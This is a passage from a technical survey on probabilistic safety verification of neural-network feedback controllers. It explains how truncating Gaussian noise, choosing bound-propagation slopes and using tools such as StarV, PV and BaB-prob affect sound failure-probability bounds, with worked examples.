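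Renormalisation hides the same mistake in a calculation that looks fully probabilistic. An analyst cuts the Gaussian at κ, rescales the remaining density so that it integrates to 1, and computes the failure probability under this new distribution. The result is the conditional probability q = P(F | A), which describes only the runs without excluded noise. With τ for the total tail mass, P(not A), the sound bound is

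P(F) ≤ q(1 − τ) + τ.

In the example loop with κ = 3, renormalised noise can never cause a failure, so q is 0. A simulation that draws from the truncated Gaussian would never produce a failure, although the loop fails about once in 100,000 runs under the real noise. With κ = 4, q is roughly 10⁻⁶, about a tenth of the true failure probability. The loop's most likely failure involves a final noise value of about 4.5σ, which the truncation removes. The sound bound at κ = 4 is 0.0032, nearly all of it from τ.

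A third error is to quote the risk of one step as the risk of the whole run. At κ = 3, the noise falls inside W with probability 99.73% at each step, but over 50 steps the guaranteed safety probability is 86.5%, or 87.4% if the steps are independent. This mistake is easy to make when a method states its confidence for one state at a time. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* learns how the disturbance varies with the state, and its disturbance bound holds with probability p (here the confidence level, not the tail mass) at any single state, which is weaker than holding along a whole trajectory.

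### What a failed check means

If the verifier does not pass the loop, line 3 of the proof is missing, so the inequality gives no bound. The verifier's result does not show that the loop is likely to fail, or even that its failure probability exceeds N · p.

The check can fail because of a looser over-approximation, but it can also fail when the computed set is exact. At κ = 4, the exact reachable set of the example loop extends towards ±0.8, well beyond the safe limit, while the true failure probability is still 9.8 × 10⁻⁶. The loop reaches states near 0.8 only after a very unlikely run of noise values close to +4σ.

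A failed check at a larger κ does not invalidate a successful one at a smaller κ. After passing at κ = 3 and failing at κ = 4, the analyst can still claim a failure probability of at most 0.135. Plain truncation with the same symmetric interval at every step cannot give a noticeably lower bound for this loop, because the state can exceed 0.6 within the 50 steps once κ is more than about 10⁻¹⁴ above 3.

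### Why the horizon must be finite

With a fixed region W, the union bound N · p grows without limit as the horizon gets longer, and the product formula 1 − (1 − p)^N approaches 1. In the example loop with κ = 3, the reachable set stays within the safe limits however many steps the verifier checks, but the union bound reaches 1 after 371 steps and then no longer guarantees any probability of safety.

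In this case the true failure probability also tends to one, but far more slowly. From any safe state, the next noise value takes the example loop out of the safe set with probability at least 2 × 10⁻⁹. The probability of surviving N steps is therefore at most (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹)^N, which tends to zero as N grows. Once the distribution of the state has settled, the actual failure rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, so the loop lasts about five million steps on average, or between five and six days at ten steps per second.

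The same argument applies to any loop with additive Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, as long as the noise-free motion from that set is also bounded. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) states more generally that safety over an infinite horizon requires bounded noise. Work on control barrier functions, which certify safety using a function of the state instead of a reachable set, therefore often uses a finite horizon too. For example, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps.

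There are exceptions when the noise is not simply added to the state. According to *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023), the infinite-horizon safety probability is the probability of safely reaching a region within the safe set that the system never leaves, or zero if no such region exists. A loop whose noise is proportional to the distance from its target can have such a region, because the noise vanishes at the target. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves, for the systems it covers, that some initial state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of.

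The accounting itself can extend to an infinite horizon if the tail mass shrinks over time. A common choice is to allow step t a risk of

δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²), for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these risks add up to δ. The truncation set must then grow at every step. For δ = 0.01 and a single Gaussian noise value per step, κ is 2.74 at the first step, 4.01 at the tenth, 4.99 at the hundredth and 5.81 at the thousandth. Unequal budgets can also be useful over a finite horizon.

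Although κ grows slowly, it has no upper limit, so the reachable sets of the example loop eventually outgrow any bounded safe set. With δ = 0.01, they extend to 0.27, 0.45 and 0.57 in the first three steps, and to 0.64 in the fourth, where the check fails. No other budget could succeed for ever, because the true probability of staying safe for ever is zero. Shrinking budgets are useful when the noise dies away, when the safe limits widen over time, or when the analyst does not know how long the loop will run. In the last case, the verifier can continue step by step, and the total risk stays below δ at whatever step the run ends, provided every check up to that step has passed.

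## Propagating the truncated noise through the neural controller

The accounting inequality gives a bound only if the verifier passes the loop, and that depends heavily on how the verifier handles the network. Given the same loop and truncation set, one sound tool can pass the loop while another does not, because the second computes looser reachable sets.

### One step of the calculation

The verifier starts with a set S_0 that contains every allowed initial state. It gets from S_t to S_{t+1} as follows:

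1. Bound propagation computes bounds on the command u that hold for every state in S_t.
2. The verifier combines these bounds with the physics to get a set P that contains f(x, π(x)) for every x in S_t.
3. It adds the truncated noise by taking the Minkowski sum of P and W, which is the set of all values p + w with p in P and w in W.
4. It encloses the result in a simple shape, such as a box. This is S_{t+1}.
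5. It checks whether S_{t+1} overlaps the unsafe set. If so, it stops with an inconclusive result. Otherwise it repeats the procedure until step N.

For intervals centred on zero, the Minkowski sum adds the half-widths, so ±0.2 and ±0.3 give ±0.5. The sum includes the case where the noise takes its most harmful value at every step.

Enclosing the set in a simple shape can overestimate its size. Suppose the dynamics rotate a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step without stretching it. A square turns into a diamond, and the smallest upright square around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the original. Repeating this for 20 steps gives a square 1,024 times as wide as the first one, although the true set has not grown.

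In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) merge the second, third and fourth operations for linear dynamics. For each face of the next set, they substitute CROWN's linear bounds on the controller into the dynamics, maximise the result over the current set, and add the worst-case noise value. The sets can be boxes or polytopes. Adding faces tightens the sets, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of faces.

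### The best possible result for the example loop

In the example loop, every set is an interval from −r to r. If the verifier handled the network exactly, the controller would halve the state and the noise would add up to κσ:

r_{t+1} = 0.5r_t + κσ.

Starting from r_0 = 0, this gives r_t = 2κσ(1 − 2^{−t}), which rises towards 2κσ. The largest truncation level that passes for any number of steps is therefore κ = 3, for which the probability of failure over 50 steps is at most 0.135. Many set-based tools give much looser bounds.

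### Bounding the state and the command separately

The simplest approach computes an interval for the command and then forgets which state produced which command. For |x| ≤ r, each hidden neuron outputs a value between 0 and r, so u, their difference, lies between −r and r. This interval is exact, because the controller does produce every command in it. But if the verifier now treats x and u as unrelated, x + 0.5u can be as large as r + 0.5r, and the recursion becomes

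r_{t+1} = 1.5r_t + κσ.

At κ = 3 the radius is 0.3 after one step and 0.75 after two, which is outside the safe set. The radius grows, even though the controller halves the state, because the calculation pairs the state x = r with the command u = r, which the network outputs only at x = −r.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, explain that such methods treat the controller as an adversary. The methods are fast and work with almost any network, but they cannot account for the controller's stabilising effect. Keeping the command as a function of the state instead captures this effect but usually takes more computation.

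Everett and colleagues compared two ways of using CROWN on a double integrator with a small ReLU controller and no noise. They measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of a box around simulated states, minus 1. Using CROWN only to get an interval for the command gave an error of 654,556. Substituting CROWN's linear bounds into the dynamics reduced the error to 1,590 and took no longer to compute.

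### Linear bounds and the choice of slope

Linear bounds preserve the link between state and command, but they require choosing a slope for the lower bound. For a neuron whose input z ranges from −r to r, the upper bound is (z + r)/2, and the lower bound can be αz for any α from 0 to 1. In the example loop, the choice of α determines whether the analysis can prove anything with truncated noise.

The command is u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). For an upper bound on u, the verifier takes the upper line for the first neuron and subtracts the lower line for the second:

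u ≤ (−x + r)/2 − αx = −(½ + α)x + r/2.

Substituting this into the dynamics gives

x + 0.5u ≤ (¾ − α/2)x + r/4.

The coefficient of x is positive for every allowed α, so the right-hand side is largest at x = r, where it equals (1 − α/2)r. The lower bound is the mirror image. The recursion is therefore

r_{t+1} = (1 − α/2)r_t + κσ.

Slopes of 0, 0.5 and 1 give factors of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. With a factor of 0.75, the radius approaches 4κσ, so the loop passes for 50 steps only if κ is at most 1.5. A Gaussian value falls outside ±1.5σ with probability 0.134. Multiplying that by 50 gives 6.7, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. The table compares the methods over the full 50 steps.

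| Treatment of the network | Growth factor | First unsafe step at κ = 3 | Largest κ that passes | Union bound at that κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 1.5 | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 50 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 45 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | 0.5 | none | 3 | 0.135 |

With slope 1, the bounds on the network are still loose. At x = −r, the upper line allows a command of 2r, but the network's actual command is r. The result is exact only because the line equals the actual command at x = r, the state that determines the next upper limit.

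All of these slopes are used in practice. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* explains that choosing the same slope for the upper and lower lines reproduces two older methods, Fast-Lin and DeepZ.

On a range symmetric about zero, that common slope is 0.5. According to the same primer (2021), CROWN picks a slope of 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever encloses the smaller area. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) gives the rule as a slope of 1 if the neuron's range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and 0 otherwise.

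The example loop is the tie case. Both neurons range from −r to r, both get slope 1, and CROWN computes the exact answer. However, a tiny rounding error can break this result. If the first set reaches even slightly further up than down, ReLU(x) keeps slope 1 but ReLU(−x) gets slope 0. The verifier then halves the upper side of the set and leaves the lower side at full length before adding the noise. This makes the lower side longer, and at the next step the roles reverse. At κ = 3, the set extends to 0.75 on one side after three steps, and the check fails. Over a long horizon, the two sides alternate between about 3κσ and 4κσ, which again limits κ to 1.5.

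Optimising the slopes removes this fragility, but the result depends on which bound the tool optimises. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how α-CROWN starts from CROWN's slopes and improves them by gradient descent, with separate slopes for the upper and lower bounds. In the example loop, slope 0 gives the tightest interval for the command alone, the exact range from −r to r. However, it gives a growth factor of 1 when the verifier substitutes the lines into the dynamics. To find slope 1, the optimiser has to tighten the bound on the next state, which includes the dynamics.

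### How wider noise loosens the bounds

In the example loop, the growth factor does not depend on κ, because both neurons switch at x = 0 and every set contains that point. Larger networks have neurons that switch at many states, so the truncation level affects the growth factor.

LeCates and Wu call a neuron unstable if its input range includes both negative and positive values. A stable neuron is either always off or always on over the current set, so its linear bounds are exact. LeCates and Wu point out that tighter input ranges make fewer neurons unstable and give the remaining unstable neurons tighter bounds. Widening W enlarges the set that enters the network, so more neurons become unstable, the bounds on the command loosen, and the next set is larger again. For a neuron with range −a to a, the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line has area a²/2, so doubling the range quadruples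 the area.

To show the effect, we add two hidden neurons to the example loop that both compute ReLU(x − 0.4), one with output weight +1 and the other with −1. Their outputs cancel, so the loop behaves exactly as before. We keep slope 1 for the original neurons and use CROWN's rule for the new pair.

At κ = 2 the state never exceeds 0.4. Both new neurons are off throughout, they add no error, and the loop passes. At κ = 3 the second set reaches 0.45 and the new neurons become unstable. Their ranges extend much further below zero than above, so their lower lines have slope 0. At x = r the verifier adds r − 0.4 for the first neuron and subtracts nothing for the second. For r above 0.4, the upper limit of the set therefore follows

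r_{t+1} = 0.5r_t + 0.5(r_t − 0.4) + 0.3 = r_t + 0.1.

The limit rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and then to 0.65, so the check fails at step 4. The level with a useful union bound fails the check, while the level that passes has a union bound of 2.3. Optimised slopes would reduce this error but not remove it.

### Sensor noise

Process noise enters after the network and affects the command only at the next step, but sensor noise changes the network's current input. If the network receives y = x + v, where the state x lies in [−r, r] and the sensor error v is truncated to [−s, s], the verifier must bound the network's output over every measurement from −(r + s) to r + s. The method of Everett and colleagues handles this case by computing CROWN's linear bounds over the enlarged range and then substituting the worst-case sensor error into them.

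Exact propagation of the example loop with sensor noise gives

r_{t+1} = 0.5r_t + 0.5s + κσ,

because the controller multiplies the error by −1 and the plant halves the command. With linear bounds and slope 1, the recursion becomes

r_{t+1} = 0.5r_t + s + κσ.

The sensor error now counts twice as much. Of the full s, 0.75s comes from the error passing through the steeper line and 0.25s from the wider range over which the line must hold. Slope 1 was exact without sensor noise but no longer is.

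Suppose the sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.02, a fifth of the process noise's, and the analyst truncates both at the same κ. Exact propagation allows κ = 2.73, which gives the 50 process values and 50 sensor values a total tail mass of 0.64. Linear bounds allow only κ = 2.5, which raises the total to 1.24. Because this exceeds 1, the probability guarantee is lost.

Everett and colleagues tested their method on a six-state quadrotor with a controller that had two layers of 32 neurons. The process noise was uniform within ±0.005 and the sensor noise within ±0.001. Computing 12 sets, covering 1.2 seconds of flight, took 0.11 seconds. Both noise distributions are bounded, so there was no tail to account for. Their ranges are also narrow compared with what a truncated Gaussian might require.

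### Splitting the set into cells

A verifier can recover much of the lost precision by splitting a set into cells, bounding the network on each cell, and taking the union of the results. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains that this helps because a single pair of linear bounds cannot stay close to a highly nonlinear controller over a large region.

In the example loop, one cut at zero is enough. For states between 0 and r, the neuron ReLU(x) is always on and ReLU(−x) is always off, so the verifier can use u = −x. The negative half works the same way. Cutting every set at zero and merging the halves after each step gives a growth factor of 0.5 regardless of the slope rule, but doubles the work.

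Splitting the noise interval W at zero makes both neurons stable at the first step, where the state equals the noise. At the second step the state is 0.5w_0 + w_1, which can have either sign when w_0 is negative and w_1 is positive, so both neurons are unstable again. Splitting W helps only to the extent that it narrows the set entering the network, so it is usually better to add the noise first and then split the state set where neurons switch.

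Everett and colleagues split only the set of initial states into cells. On the double integrator, using 16 cells reduced the error from 1,590 to 34. A method based on semidefinite programming had an error of 207 without cells and took 42.57 seconds, compared with 0.26 seconds for the linear bounds with 16 cells. But that test had no noise. With fresh noise at every step, even a tiny initial cell soon grows to at least the width of W, and the benefit of the initial split fades. The example loop starts from a single point, so its initial set can't be split at all. A loop with wide truncated noise needs new splits as it runs.

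Repeated cutting takes a lot of computation. Cutting each coordinate in two gives 64 cells in six dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. If the verifier also keeps the cells separate from step to step, two noise cells per step become 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, noise sequences after 50 steps. Merging the cells after each step avoids this growth but loses some precision. Cutting selectively also saves computation. Everett and colleagues simulate sample trajectories, find the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond them, and cut that one next.

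### Combining Taylor models with linear bounds

In several dimensions, a tool also loses precision each time it replaces a tilted set with a box, as in the rotation example. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, address this with Taylor models. A Taylor model describes a set as a polynomial in a few bounded variables plus an interval for the remaining error. In its linear form it is

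x = c + Az + I,

where z ranges over a box, the matrix A records how the state coordinates vary together, and I is the error interval.

Earlier tools also combined Taylor models with CROWN, but they typically turned the Taylor model into a box before analysing the network, which discarded the information in A. Shen and Chou instead run CROWN on the network as a function of z and the error interval. They require the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so that the output is again a linear Taylor model. This form would follow the turning square in the rotation example exactly. It would not help in the example loop, which has only one state and therefore no correlations between states to preserve, so the growth factor with slope 0.5 would still be 0.75.

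For a drone with known equations of motion, Shen and Chou compared their tool with immrax, which propagates intervals. Their tool produced much tighter sets at a similar speed, and immrax returned sets of infinite volume in up to 95% of cases. For a discrete-time neural network model with random initial weights, running CROWN jointly over all the steps gave slightly tighter sets than their step-by-step method but took about 100 times as long. In one test, splitting the input into eight parts reduced the volume from 91.9 to 27.6. The running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds because a graphics processor handled the parts in parallel.

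On a swarm of six coupled drones with 72 state variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large in the position coordinates as sets estimated from 100,000 simulations. Simulation can only underestimate the sets, so the true ratio may be lower. The overestimate was larger for a robot arm with ten joints, where the computed range of the tip was 0.84 in one direction, compared with 0.48 in simulation. Using 512 cells reduced the computed range only to 0.74.

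Longer horizons made the results worse for a neural controller in continuous time. The median volume of the reachable set was 1.9 times the simulated volume at the original horizon, and 18.6 times when the horizon was five times as long. These medians exclude the 42% of runs in which the set became infinite. Splitting the drone's three orientation angles into eight cells reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

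These figures probably overstate how well the method would handle truncated Gaussian noise. Shen and Chou define reachability with bounded uncertainty in the initial state, but new truncated noise enters at every step. Their representation has a fixed number of variables, so the method would have to put each new noise value into the error interval or use a larger matrix.

### Truncated disturbances on a robotic boat

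Rober and colleagues' online method truncates a Gaussian disturbance at γ standard deviations and propagates the resulting box in much the same way. It also truncates the uncertainty in the current state at γ standard deviations. To estimate the Gaussian at each step, it finds the states and disturbances that best fit a window of recent measurements, then uses the mean and covariance of those disturbances.

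Since the wind or current may change during the forecast, Rober and colleagues assume that the mean and standard deviation change by at most Δμ and Δσ per step. The disturbance box therefore widens by Δμ + γΔσ on each side at every step. The tool jax_verify then computes linear bounds on the whole closed loop, one step at a time.

In simulation, the boat followed a straight line at 0.5 metres per second, with unsafe regions half a metre to either side. When both thrusters dropped to half power, the reachable sets widened as the estimator detected the change, then settled around the slower motion. When only the right thruster failed, the sets reached the unsafe region, and the method correctly withheld its safety certificate before the boat veered off course. In a test on the water, Rober and colleagues reduced both thrusters to 30% of their commanded output, which slowed the boat from 1 to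 0.7 metres per second. A separate command station took about one millisecond to compute 20 sets covering the next eight seconds.

The controllers in these tests were not neural networks, so the speed is little evidence of how much computation it would take to bound a large one. The steering commands came from a waypoint-following program that jax_verify could not analyse. Rober and colleagues simulated that program from the estimated state and treated its future commands as known, so the reachable sets do not cover the different commands it would give if the boat drifted. The main disturbance was also a lasting loss of thrust, which tests the estimator more than the treatment of Gaussian tails.

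Rober and colleagues give no value of γ for the experiments, and their result leaves out the excluded probability. With γ = 3, that probability would be substantial. The boat's model has six state coordinates, and an eight-second forecast of 20 steps involves one initial state and 20 disturbance vectors, or 126 Gaussian values in all. Each falls outside three standard deviations with probability 0.0027, so the union bound on the excluded probability for the whole forecast is 0.34, even if the estimated mean and covariance are exactly right. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require γ = 3.95, which would make the boxes about a third wider but would not lengthen the calculation.

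## Measuring the unsafe noise inside the truncation set

When the example loop fails the check at κ = 4, the accounting inequality gives no bound, even though the noise sequences that cause the failure are extremely unlikely. The analyst can still get a bound by finding the noise inside the truncation set that leads to failure, integrating the Gaussian density over it, and adding the tail mass.

### From a pass-or-fail check to a probability

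With one noise value per step, a run of N steps corresponds to a point in N dimensions, with coordinates w_0 to w_{N−1}. Truncation confines that point to a box. For a fixed initial state the noise determines the whole trajectory, so every point in the box is either a safe run or a failing one. Let m be the probability, under the original Gaussian, that the point lies in the box and the run fails. This is the inner unsafe mass, and with τ for the total tail mass it satisfies

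m ≤ P(F) ≤ m + τ.

The lower bound holds because the failing points in the box are only some of all the failing points. The upper bound treats every point outside the box as a failure, as plain truncation does. A passed check proves that m = 0, so plain truncation is a special case. (A renormalised Gaussian gives m/(1 − τ) instead of m.)

To find the failing points, the verifier has to keep each state as a function of the noise. At κ = 5, the second reachable set of the example loop is the interval from −0.75 to 0.75, which does not show which noise values produce a state above 0.6. With the formula x_2 = 0.5w_0 + w_1, the unsafe condition becomes 0.5w_0 + w_1 > 0.6. This condition cuts a small corner off the square of allowed noise values, and the Gaussian probability of that corner is easy to compute.

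The inequality is guaranteed on both sides only if the failing region is exact. If the verifier over-approximates the state, the computed region contains the true one, so its mass is at least m and the upper bound still holds. The lower bound is no longer valid, because the computed region may contain no failing run. To get a lower bound, a tool must separately find noise that certainly causes failure.

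### The example loop with the cut at 5σ

A Gaussian value falls outside ±5σ with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the tail mass over 50 steps is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. For the inner part, the state at each step is a weighted sum of the noise values so far, and the run is unsafe at that step if the sum lies above 0.6 or below −0.6. Each condition defines a half-space of noise sequences. The sum is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most 0.1155, so the two half-spaces together have a probability of at most 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. Over 50 steps the union bound gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, and the total is

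P(F) ≤ 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ + 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ = 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

Plain truncation gave 0.135, about 3,500 times as much. The new bound is four times the true failure probability of 9.8 × 10⁻⁶.

This calculation slightly overcounts, because the half-spaces extend beyond the box and already include some of the noise in the tail. About a quarter of the loop's failures involve a noise value beyond 5σ. Leaving those out gives m ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the failure probability is between 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ by the two-sided result. In this linear loop the analyst could drop the tail term, because the formula for the state holds for all noise and the half-spaces cover every failure. With a larger network, the verifier's formula or bounds usually hold only for noise in the box, so the tail term is necessary.

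Moving the cut outwards now costs very little:

| κ | Tail mass over 50 steps | Bound with 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the inner part |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Under plain truncation, any cut noticeably beyond 3σ makes the check fail. When the unsafe noise inside the truncation set is measured, the reachable set can overlap the unsafe set without failing the check. Widening the cut then adds to the inner mass only the actual probability of the extra noise, which is tiny, and the tail shrinks much faster than the box grows. Going from 5σ to 6σ widens each interval by a fifth and divides the tail by about 290.

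### How loose network bounds spoil the result

The far cut is cheap only if the verifier describes the state accurately over the whole box. Suppose it uses CROWN's linear bounds with slope 1, which were good enough for plain truncation at κ = 3. If the state lies between −r_t and r_t, the upper bound on the next state is

x_{t+1} ≤ 0.25x_t + 0.25r_t + w_t.

At κ = 5, r_t approaches 1. Applying the bound recursively gives an upper bound on the true state that is linear in the noise. Its mean approaches 0.33 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.103, so it exceeds 0.6 with a probability of about 0.5% per step. Summing this probability over both sides and 50 steps gives 0.44, which is worse than the 0.135 from plain truncation.

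The looseness comes from r_t, which grows with κ. For these bounds the best κ is near 3.6, where the inner part is about 0.022 and the tail 0.016, for a total of roughly 0.04. This improves on plain truncation by a factor of three or four, whereas exact functions improve on it by a factor of thousands. Splitting each state set at zero makes the bounds on this controller exact and recovers the bound of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

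### ProbStars

Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, present a verification tool that carries out this calculation for networks with ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, and for control loops with linear physics. Its central data structure is the ProbStar. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines it by a centre c, a matrix V, a set of linear constraints and a Gaussian distribution. It represents the states

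x = c + Vα, with Cα ≤ d and α ~ N(μ, Σ).

The variables in α are random, and the constraints Cα ≤ d truncate their distribution. The probability of a ProbStar is the probability that α satisfies these constraints.

A linear layer changes only c and V. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, exact star-set analysis splits the ProbStar into two copies, one constrained to inputs of at least zero, which passes the value on, and one with the opposite constraint, which sets the value to zero. The distribution of α never changes. After the last layer, the tool adds the unsafe condition as one more constraint and computes the Gaussian probability of the α values that satisfy all the constraints.

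StarV does not renormalise the truncated Gaussian. For each query, it reports the unsafe probability inside the input set, along with a minimum and a maximum over the unbounded input space. The minimum assumes that no input outside the set is unsafe, and the maximum assumes that all of them are, so they correspond to the lower and upper bounds in m ≤ P(F) ≤ m + τ.

Tran and colleagues tested the tool on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. In one query, the exact analysis took 1,287 seconds and produced 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 were unsafe. The unsafe probability inside the input set was 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, but the maximum unsafe probability over all inputs was 0.0134. Almost all of that maximum is probability in the excluded tails, so the precision of the network analysis had little effect on the upper bound. The input set's probability of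 0.9866 matches five independent Gaussian inputs, each truncated at three standard deviations.

To save time, the tool can discard any intermediate set whose probability falls below a threshold and add that probability to the upper bound. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the same query took 228 seconds and left 4,874 sets, but the upper bound on the inner unsafe probability rose from 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.054.

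The number of sets is a more serious obstacle in a control loop. In the example loop, both neurons switch at zero, so every command after the first splits each set in two. By step 50 there are 2⁴⁹ (about 6 × 10¹⁴) sets, one for each sequence of signs. They all follow the same formula, but a tool that splits at every switch and never merges sets treats them separately. Filtering does not help, because at most 100,000 disjoint sets can each have a probability of 10⁻⁵ or more. Long before step 50, the filter would discard nearly all of the probability and push the upper bound close to 1.

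### The cruise-control results

The StarV experiments test an adaptive cruise controller that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Tran and colleagues report a probability of 0.9512 that the controller satisfies its specification, for horizons of 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps. The 50-step analysis took 29 seconds. A competing method, which computes how far the specification is from being violated, took 357 seconds and found a positive margin throughout. If the specification holds for every state in the initial set, the remaining 0.0488 is presumably probability excluded by the truncation, not a risk of failure. That would also explain why the reported probability is the same at every horizon.

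For a different specification of the cruise controller, Tran gives the probability that the car gets too close to the one ahead at some step up to T and stays too close for the next five steps. This probability is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ for T = 10, 0.019 for T = 20 and 0.012 for T = 30. Extending T can only add ways for the event to occur, so the probability cannot fall between T = 20 and T = 30 unless something else in the set-up changed.

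These probabilities are also conditional on a random initial set, which enters the calculation once, whereas the example loop draws a new noise value at every step. The cruise-control results therefore show that a ProbStar can pass through a neural controller dozens of times, but they do not test what happens as the number of noise variables grows.

### Numerical integration and soundness

The Gaussian probability of a general polytope has no closed formula, so StarV computes it numerically. Errors in this step can make a bound unsound even when every set is correct. In another ACAS Xu query, all 500 output sets were unsafe, so the inner unsafe probability equals the full input probability of 0.9866. The filtered analysis of the same query gives an upper bound of 0.9853, which is lower than the probability it should bound, so at least one of the integrals is off by about 0.001. An error of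 that size hardly matters for a probability near 1, but it is about 100 times as large as a risk budget of 10⁻⁵.

The small probabilities are also doubtful. For the query with an exact result of 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, ten million random samples should produce about 90 unsafe outputs, but the reported Monte Carlo estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to four. This gap is too large to be chance, so either one of the calculations is wrong or they used different input distributions.

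*A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) aims for fully guaranteed probability bounds. The method divides each input's range into intervals and weights each interval by its probability. Combining one interval per input gives a box, whose weight is the product of the interval weights. The method propagates each box separately through the network as a zonotope, a symmetric polytope that linear layers map without loss. The total weight of the output sets that lie entirely inside the property is a lower bound on its probability, and the total weight of all the sets that touch it is an upper bound.

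Over-approximating the network can only move a box from the "certain" group to the "possible" group, so both bounds stay sound. The analyst never integrates over a slanted region. In a two-input example with Gaussian inputs, splitting each distribution into 10 pieces bounded the probability of one output condition between 0 and 0.1. With 100 pieces, the bounds were 0.06 and 0.07. With 1,000 pieces, they were 0.066 and 0.067, and the computation took three seconds.

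Small probabilities are harder to bound tightly. For the ACAS Xu query above, Goubault and Putot used 600,000 boxes and obtained a range of 0 to 0.020 in 46 seconds. The filtered ProbStar result they compare it with has a higher upper limit, 0.053, and took 207 seconds. However, their upper limit of 0.020 is still about a thousand times the exact ProbStar value.

The zonotope version requires bounded, independent inputs. The simpler version, which uses only intervals, handles distributions with unbounded support, and Goubault and Putot say that extending the zonotope version to handle them is mostly implementation work. Until that is done, the analyst has to add the tail probability separately, which raises the upper bound in the ACAS Xu query from 0.020 to 0.033.

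### Branch and bound on the noise

Cutting every input into equal pieces wastes effort on regions that are obviously safe. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, present an algorithm, PV, that cuts only where the answer is still open. It starts with the whole input space as one box and the trivial bounds 0 and 1 on the probability of satisfying the property. It then repeats these steps:

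1. Select the undecided boxes with the largest probability.
2. Bound the network's output on each box with a method such as CROWN.
3. Add the probability of every box that certainly satisfies the property to the lower bound, and subtract the probability of every box that certainly violates it from the upper bound.
4. Split the remaining boxes and continue.

The algorithm accepts unbounded boxes, so the analyst does not have to choose κ. It splits a coordinate that is unbounded in both directions at zero, then splits the unbounded parts at ±1, ±2, ±4, ±8 and so on. For a standard Gaussian, only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the probability lies beyond ±8. Any probability still undecided remains in the gap between the two bounds, so the algorithm accounts for the tail automatically.

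When Gaussian coordinates are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides' intervals. For correlated noise, Boetius and colleagues keep independent standard Gaussians as the inputs and add a linear layer at the front of the network that turns them into the correlated noise. They prove that the bounds are sound but do not account for floating-point rounding errors in the probabilities. On a robustness test with ACAS Xu, their method, PV, took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound method.

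To apply PV to a control loop, the analyst can unroll the loop into one large network whose inputs are all the noise values. A safe state must lie between two limits, so the algorithm can certify safety only on boxes that are bounded in every noise coordinate that affects the state. The splitting rule first cuts each coordinate at zero, so every such box lies within a single combination of signs. With 50 noise values there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, each with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The analyst would therefore do better to start from a finite box, such as ±5σ in every coordinate, and add the tail mass by hand.

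*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the sign of a neuron's input instead of on the network's inputs, so each branch corresponds to a region with slanted sides. Linear bounds on the network give a smaller and a larger polytope of inputs, whose probabilities bound the branch's contribution from below and above. A ReLU network has only finitely many neurons to split on, so with exact probabilities the method always reaches an answer.

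The advantage of this approach depends on the number of inputs. Using benchmarks from a 2025 verification competition, Wang and Tsiotras checked whether specifications hold with probability at least 0.95 under Gaussian noise, with a limit of two minutes per problem. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, PV settled 92% of the problems and the better version of BaB-prob settled 48%. On language-processing networks with 30 inputs, PV settled 42% and BaB-prob settled nearly all. On control tasks with two to five inputs, PV settled 92% and BaB-prob settled 100%. An unrolled loop with 50 noise values is closer in dimension to the 30-input case, although its network is also much deeper.

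BaB-prob requires bounded inputs. For unbounded noise, Wang and Tsiotras substitute a confidence set, and in their small test problems they truncate the Gaussian to a ball containing 99.7% of its probability. Accounting for the excluded 0.003 lowers a certified probability of 0.95 only to 0.947. But if the target failure probability is 10⁻⁵, the excluded probability is 300 times the target, so the confidence set would have to be much larger.

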